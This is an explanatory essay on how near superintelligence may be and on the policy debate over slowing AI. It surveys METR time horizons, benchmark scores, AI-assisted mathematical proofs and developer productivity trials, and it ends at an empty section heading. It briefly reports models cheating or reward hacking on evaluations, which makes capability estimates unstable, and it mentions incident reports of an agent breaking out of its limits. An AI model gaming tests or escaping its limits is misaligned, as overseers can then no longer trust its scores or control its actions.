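# How near is superintelligence, and should AI be slowed down?

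## The question and the positions

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds in virtually every field. For decades, it was discussed mainly by philosophers and science-fiction writers. In September 2026, two members of the US Congress proposed banning it, and President Donald Trump promised at the United Nations to encourage it. Several heads of the companies that build the most capable AI systems now say that superintelligence is close, and some of them ask for limits on their own industry. Their critics disagree with them about the timing or the limits, which are separate questions.

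### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential definition of it in the 1990s. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. He left open how it would be built, and argued that it would exist within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033.

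Politicians use the word for much less capable systems. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote the bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would apply to a machine that only equalled people, so its threshold is close to AGI. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a different version, in which the system has to exceed people across most domains. Trump uses the term most broadly. He told the UN General Assembly that the US government would from then on write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in its documents,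 whatever the system can do.

Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out that there is no generally agreed technical threshold for superintelligence. So two people can agree about every existing machine and still disagree about whether superintelligence is near.

Recursive self-improvement means using AI to build better AI, and it comes in degrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) quotes a description of the range by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. At one end are jobs that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, with no human intervention or understanding. Only this extreme counts as "full" recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do it but may be able to in the near future.

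An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes progress faster and faster. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that one would follow if a machine far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control (reprinted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

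Both sides of the present dispute can find support in that paper. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Its argument implies that machines would improve, but not how quickly. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, in which case a cleverer machine could still make slow progress. Economists have since modeled this possibility formally.

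### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a very large network of adjustable numbers called weights, and it learns its abilities through training instead of having them written in by hand. In pretraining, engineers run an enormous body of text and other data through the network and have it predict each next fragment. An automatic procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage of training, and it gives a model its basic capabilities.

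Engineers can measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposed it, alongside other evaluations, as a basis for common safety thresholds. The comparison with IQ is loose because perplexity measures prediction, and a model that predicts well may still fail at a long practical task or behave badly during one.

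After pretraining, developers train the model further, much of it by reinforcement learning. They set the model tasks, such as a programming problem with tests that the code must pass, and adjust the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. The method works best where a computer can check the result, which helps explain why models have improved so quickly at programming and mathematics. It is also one way developers turn a model into an agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.

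AI progress depends on computation, algorithms and data. More computation has so far reliably brought better models, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) says that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws, and that if the trend continues for another one or two years, it will probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In their original form, however, scaling laws relate computation to prediction error. They don't guarantee that lower error will keep leading to broader ability, although the evidence so far supports this well.

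Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. An improvement that cuts the computation needed to a third has a "compute multiplier" of three. A company that adopts it and also quadruples its computation raises its "effective compute", the product of the multiplier and the computation, twelvefold. Recursive self-improvement would work through software improvements of this kind, since AI can propose algorithms, write the training code and construct practice tasks. It cannot create chips in the same way, and the same chips have to serve customers, train new models and run the experiments that show which ideas work. A company can also hold back one activity while continuing another. UA.News reports that when Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, its smaller research projects continued.

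### "Superintelligence is arriving"

On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a long statement on X saying that superintelligence "is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will have great consequences (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). He was responding to news from the day before, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have found a proof, with Claude's help, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

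Wang's reasoning starts in December 2024, when, as Raj (2026) recounts in *Superintelligence is arriving*, OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in a demanding American mathematics competition for school students. Those problems take more raw intellect than most engineers need at work, yet the models of the time could not do an engineer's job. Wang concludes that they lacked knowledge of the field, context and practical execution, and that progress in these areas has since produced models that program, find security holes and act as general assistants. He now sees the same pattern at a higher level. He argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so models should soon be able to automate it, and that to surpass people everywhere they still need "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation".

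Raj noted on 23 November that mathematicians were still examining the Riemann proof. Three days later Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #196*, treated the hypothesis as proved and reported that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even a flawless proof would leave a gap in Wang's argument, because a proof needs no laboratory or patients. Experimentation, which Wang lists among the remaining gaps but treats as minor, may be the slow part of medicine or materials science, and in AI research it uses scarce chips.

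Wang's recommendations are vaguer than his prediction. He calls it "lazy" to think superintelligence is inevitable, rejects a "handover" of society to AI, and wants the industry to leave its "default path". ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a second post, in which he praises Meta for delaying a model on safety grounds. He also points to the call by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, for laboratories to devote most of their computation to customers instead of self-improvement. In remarks collected by Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Wang never offers to slow Meta down or asks the government to step in.

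### Three questions in one

Wang's statement, like much of the public debate, moves from an observation about how fast capabilities are rising now, to a forecast about whether that rise will lead to superintelligence within years, to advice about what companies and governments should do. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI capabilities are improving at a steady, rapid rate and expects AI to become superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years. But he doubts that slowing down would help against an intelligence explosion. If a threshold for one exists, he argues, halving the rate of progress would only delay the explosion, say from 2032 to 2037. The reverse combination is just as coherent. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told her followers that "there is no risk superintelligence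 is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Someone who agrees with her can still want strict rules on surveillance or automated weapons, neither of which requires superintelligence.

### Who wants what

By late 2026, proposals ranged from prohibiting AI development to encouraging it. A ban has no set end, a pause stops development for a time, and pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei (2026) proposed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, assuring readers that "Progress will still seem fast". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called a stop or a pause both infeasible and undesirable. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds that absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he repeats a comparison to driving in thick fog near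 the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car but Amodei proposes slowing down.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 sets out the self-policing position. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) describes it as a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews of the technology, and names Meta and Anthropic among the signatories. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fall outside this range of positions. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did.

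| Position | Holder | What the holder wants |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Sanders and Casar | A permanent prohibition on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new federal agency has set rules |
| Pause | Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | A halt to AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiations with China on a joint slowdown |
| Pacing | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A legally enforced slower growth of capabilities, without a stop |
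| Voluntary self-policing | Alexandr Wang, Meta | Safety commitments by the companies themselves, under the September accord |
| Full speed | Donald Trump | Encouragement of AI, with no attempt to "rein it in" |
| Ordinary technology | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Resilience against accidents and misuse, in place of drastic limits on development |

The rows overlap. Anthropic signed the voluntary accord, and its chief executive says that only a law will make every company comply. OpenAI doesn't fit neatly into any row, because it wants to keep building smarter AI but with "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The positions also have unequal prospects. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections,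 Sanders addressed his demand to "the new Democratic majority", but a bill still needs either the signature of a president who opposes it or enough votes to override his veto.

### What evidence could settle

Test scores are the most direct evidence of how fast AI is progressing, because researchers can give the same tasks to one model after another. However, they only measure performance on those tasks, which are usually tidier than a job. Controlled experiments, in which researchers give AI to some people but not others and compare the results, come closer to real work. These studies take months, and the models in them are often out of date by the time the results are published. Figures on adoption and productivity show what has changed in the economy, but they can lag well behind what models can do, so weak figures are poor evidence that capabilities have stalled.

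Whether superintelligence could follow within years depends largely on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and AI companies hold the best data on that. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure because METR used non-public data and Anthropic's own capability index, as Smith points out. Economic models can show how strong the feedback from AI to AI research must be before progress accelerates by itself, but the results depend on quantities that nobody has measured well. Surveys of experts record informed opinion, which has a short track record on a technology without precedent.

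Incident reports are more relevant to the choice of policy. One well-documented case of an agent breaking out of its limits proves that this can happen, but a collection of cases doesn't show how often it happens unless someone also counts the uneventful runs. Some of the disagreement over policy would remain even with complete data on today's models. Amodei and Lifland both take full recursive self-improvement seriously as a near possibility. Lifland wants a pause because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years and an agreement with China. Amodei does not want one because he believes careful companies under good laws can make the risks very small.

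## Test scores and task length over time

The best models soon score close to the maximum on most AI tests. Researchers then write a harder test, whose scores can't be compared with those on the old one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this long kept researchers from drawing a trend line over many years. In 2025 METR solved the problem by putting tasks from several tests on a single scale, the time a skilled person needs for each, and measuring how far up the scale each model could get.

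### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization measures task length. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one very slow attempt has little influence on it. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

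METR then connects the model to software that gives it tools and has it attempt every task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs. Programs score the results. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the work.

The last step is to fit a curve of success against task length. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's 50% horizon, the curve has the form

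p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/β), the 80% horizon, which can be far shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives 14 hours at 50% and one hour at 80%. On those figures β is about 0.5, and halving the length of a task raises the odds of success by only about 44%. So a model with a horizon of nearly two working days could still fail one time in five at a task of one hour.

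A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows the code would often be much quicker.

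### From minutes to a working week

The table combines METR's published estimates at 50% success. The GPT-5 value predates a March 2026 correction, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
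| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The estimates depend on the choice of tasks. On METR's first task set, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, more than an hour below the value in the table. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set, and most of the new estimates fell within the wide error ranges of the old ones.

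A further METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the times given for people in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

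The horizon's estimated doubling time depends mainly on the starting year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. METR's January 2026 figures give 196 days for the whole series, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. The November update gives 3.6 months. The table shows a similar rate, with the horizon growing about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or doubling every 4.6 months.

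A line fitted to only the latest models tells us more about the current pace, but it rests on fewer points, so one unusual model can tilt it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to the growing use of reinforcement learning. Its writer expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figure shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

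### Extending the line

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times (log₂ 10.4) to reach it. A working year of 2,000 hours needs 7 doublings. Multiplying the number of doublings by the doubling time gives the time from March 2026 to each date.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
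|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

The November result is a rough test of the two doubling times. For September 2026, six months after March, the four-month line gives a horizon of about 45 hours and the seven-month line about 29. METR's figure of a working week, or 40 hours, is closer to the four-month line. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and using METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a month of work in April 2027 and a year of work in May 2028, so the new measurement hardly changes the dates projected from the four-month line.

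All of these dates assume that growth stays exponential. METR tested other shapes on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Some researchers still expect growth to become faster than exponential. Todd reports that they argue a model that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader replied to him that junior programmers who handle tasks of a few weeks well cannot necessarily lead a project of several years. This seems to me a good reason to doubt that skill at longer tasks follows automatically, but it does not show that growth must slow.

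The calculation also keeps the 50% success standard and the kind of task in METR's collection. A month-long task here is a single well-specified piece of work, not a month of somebody's job. Several forecasts of AGI add further assumptions to the same trend.

The starting value is itself uncertain. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the older tasks, and Todd notes that the longest of those took 30 hours. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. The journalist Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 already solved so many of the hardest tasks that its error range ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The longer tasks from November partly address this problem, but how long they take humans is less certain.

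Cheating is harder to deal with. In June, METR's task-length estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting such a run as a failure may penalise a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR said the figures were not robust. The 25-fold spread is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the four-month rate, and longer tasks alone will not remove it.

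### One scale from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, joins dozens of benchmarks in it; Todd counted 37 in May. The method comes from educational testing. Each model gets one number for capability, C, and each benchmark gets one for difficulty, D, and another for steepness, a. The expected score is

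1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. A computer then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test become comparable through other models that took both, which lets the index continue after individual benchmarks become too easy. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Only the differences between models mean anything.

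GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led with 166 in September 2026. By November, the newer Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI held the top two places. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year.

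These rates agree surprisingly well with METR's. Naam cites a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every four months at 15 points a year, and every seven and a half months at 8 points a year. This agreement is only partly independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that had taken both kinds of test. Still, the 2024 acceleration is unlikely to be only an artifact of METR's tasks, given this agreement.

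Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same break in several measures and links it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It warns that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Models also differ in ways that a single overall score doesn't show. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The software score is probably more relevant to someone worried about AI that improves AI, and Todd preferred Anthropic's internal index for that reason.

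### Tests that lasted months

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest ones. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved 98%. Epoch measured 97.6% and declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the one problem no AI had yet solved.

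The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Correct answers to flawed problems can be marked wrong, so some early models may have deserved slightly higher scores. The corrections cannot explain a rise from 5% to almost 98%, but they matter a great deal when two models are a few points apart. In November, thezvi noted that Epoch's reviews had also found severe problems in some other commonly used benchmarks.

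The ARC-AGI-3 test stayed hard for AI for about six months. It puts an agent into a small game-like world without instructions, and the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People solve essentially all of these worlds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best AI score of 0.5% around its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

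Astra produced both scores. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation's standard harness, which produced the 62.7% score, deletes the model's internal reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face equal conditions. A second harness let Astra keep its reasoning between moves, and it scored 99.9%. The 62.7% score is the one to use when comparing Astra with Opus 5, but 99.9% seems the better guide to what Astra can do in a sensible product, since a person playing the game would also remember what they had just tried.

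Astra also took about half as many actions per level as human players on average, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the foundation does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the worlds are closed and follow fixed rules. Astra scored much lower on tests that resemble office work, with 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step processes.

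### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Unlike benchmark questions, open problems in mathematics have no existing answer for a model to memorise, but this only helps if the problem really is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems from the list of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list online, objected that the model had found published solutions he did not know about. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake.

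A year later the claims were far larger and the checks much stronger. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* instead counts 706 significant results, and Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, counts more than 350 findings. The most celebrated result was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker relative of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human would have received an instant Fields Medal for it. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, but OpenAI cautioned that the others could contain errors.

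The Navier-Stokes problem is, roughly, whether a smooth flow can break down by itself under the equations that engineers use for liquids and gases. OpenAI claimed a solution in September. An academic then suggested that its model had drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies (Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper with a stronger result. They claim that a fluid that starts calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. That article still counts the Poincaré conjecture as the only one solved of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million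 dollars each, while Understanding AI treats Navier-Stokes as solved since September.

The Riemann Hypothesis has much firmer support. Alpöge released his proof on the same day in Lean, where a small program called a kernel checks each step against the axioms. A file can pass this check and still prove the wrong thing if its theorem is misstated. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore reports that experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, before the proof existed, and that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. It also reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof, so an error would have to get past all of them.

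Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the shortened version of the proof on 26 November and found no errors. He is also writing a human-readable account, which had reached 265 pages and still lacked some steps. The Clay institute has not decided whether to pay the prize. Its rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance, and its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). The theorem is about as certain as computer checking can make it, but no person yet fully understands why it is true.

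The result surprised people who follow the field closely. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler case that he understood, after which Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me". *Understanding AI* suggests that a model could prove the Riemann Hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming.

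### Whether the scores carry over to other work

METR looked for this limit directly in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of them good enough to use, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Both tasks need judgment, and no program can mark them. There were too few such tasks to show much about how fast models are improving, but METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

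Critics had long said that METR's ordinary tasks were too tidy. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. He draws partly on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work, such as automatic scoring, no interaction with other people and few penalties for mistakes. METR accepts much of this criticism. It found that agents did markedly worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. In reply to the criticism that the trend exists only in software, METR examined other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, which is stronger evidence for the trend than for any particular number of hours.

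Naam estimates the size of the gap from figures Google and OpenAI published about their own research work. He calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes a generous adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates for current models based on METR's tasks and the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the difference is that experts who know a project work faster than METR's newcomers, perhaps up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

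He also argues that real-world horizons grow much more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. The evidence for this is mixed. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March, and 35% of tasks twice that long by October. The length of task they can complete at a modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, and progress looks slow mainly at high reliability. A company needs high reliability if it wants to leave agents unsupervised, but may not if it can run many attempts and keep the best.

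Newer models still show this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

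Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, rejects METR's scale itself in *The latest AI scaling graph*, on the grounds that human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Experts took almost 24 hours on one METR task, a payment program full of awkward rules about currencies and time zones, but what slows people down in such work may not be hard for a computer. The reply is that human time only has to predict success on average, and it does, since models fail more often as tasks get longer. But the relation is loose, as GPT-5 showed by always solving some tasks and always failing others.

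In the same May 2025 essay, Marcus ridiculed a prediction that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks longer than an hour. OpenAI's figures for March 2026 suggest he was right about the date. By October its agents were finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so the forecast looks more premature than absurd. Marcus still denies that Astra is AGI.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who led research at Meta for many years, makes the deeper objection that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot foresee the results of its actions as an animal can. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against this, because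 Astra had to learn the rules of unfamiliar worlds by acting in them, but those worlds were small, fully predictable and made of symbols. Better scores in mathematics and programming cannot refute LeCun's claim about the physical world, because they would be just as high if he were right.

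## Controlled experiments on what AI adds to human work

Benchmarks measure how well an AI model works alone. They don't measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. A model's performance alone can differ a lot from its uplift, because people spend time writing instructions, waiting and checking the output. Suppose a task takes a programmer two hours. An agent attempts it in ten minutes, and the programmer spends thirty minutes checking the attempt, then does the whole task by hand if the agent failed. If the agent succeeds half the time, the task takes 100 minutes on average, which saves 20 minutes. If it succeeds a quarter of the time, the average is 130 minutes, which is 10 minutes longer than working without the agent.

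A randomized controlled trial measures what AI adds to people's work by randomly assigning who can use the tool, or which tasks they can use it for. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference too large to be luck probably comes from the tool. Simply comparing people who use AI with people who don't is a poor way to measure this, since keen users may differ from others in skill or in the work they choose.

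### Experienced programmers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The sixteen developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects and had an average of five years' experience on their project. They listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

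The developers finished 246 tasks of about two hours each. Adjusted for predicted difficulty, the tasks with AI took 19% longer than those without it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

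The developers could tell which tasks would take longer, as their predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They were wrong only about whether AI would speed them up or slow them down. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time coding and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and idling. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from the AI, and Becker and colleagues think that people working on new or unfamiliar code could still have gained a good deal.

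Several earlier studies had found gains, but some counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. In METR's trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per predicted hour of work, so a study that counted lines might have reported the slowdown as a large gain.

The slowdown supports the view that benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness, but only for the tools of early 2025. The gap between perceived and measured speed remains more relevant because it casts doubt on all self-reported uplift figures, including the estimates of Anthropic's staff about their own work. METR still uses self-reports. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked separately about speed and the value of the work produced. It called surveys flawed but useful because they are cheap and can address questions that are otherwise intractable.

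### METR's second attempt

METR started a new trial with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI cut completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include zero.

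By then, many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks means the trial misses the largest gains. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

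METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its raw figures understate the gain, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" of the size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for which tasks and developers took part, using values that its author deliberately chose to lean high. The returning developers' swing from slowdown to speed-up is limited support for rapid progress, because it comes from ten people who picked their own tasks. Developers' refusals to work without AI are also hard to interpret. Some developers in the first trial said that AI made the work less effortful, and people may want to keep using a tool for that reason even if it saves them no time.

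### Novices in a biology laboratory

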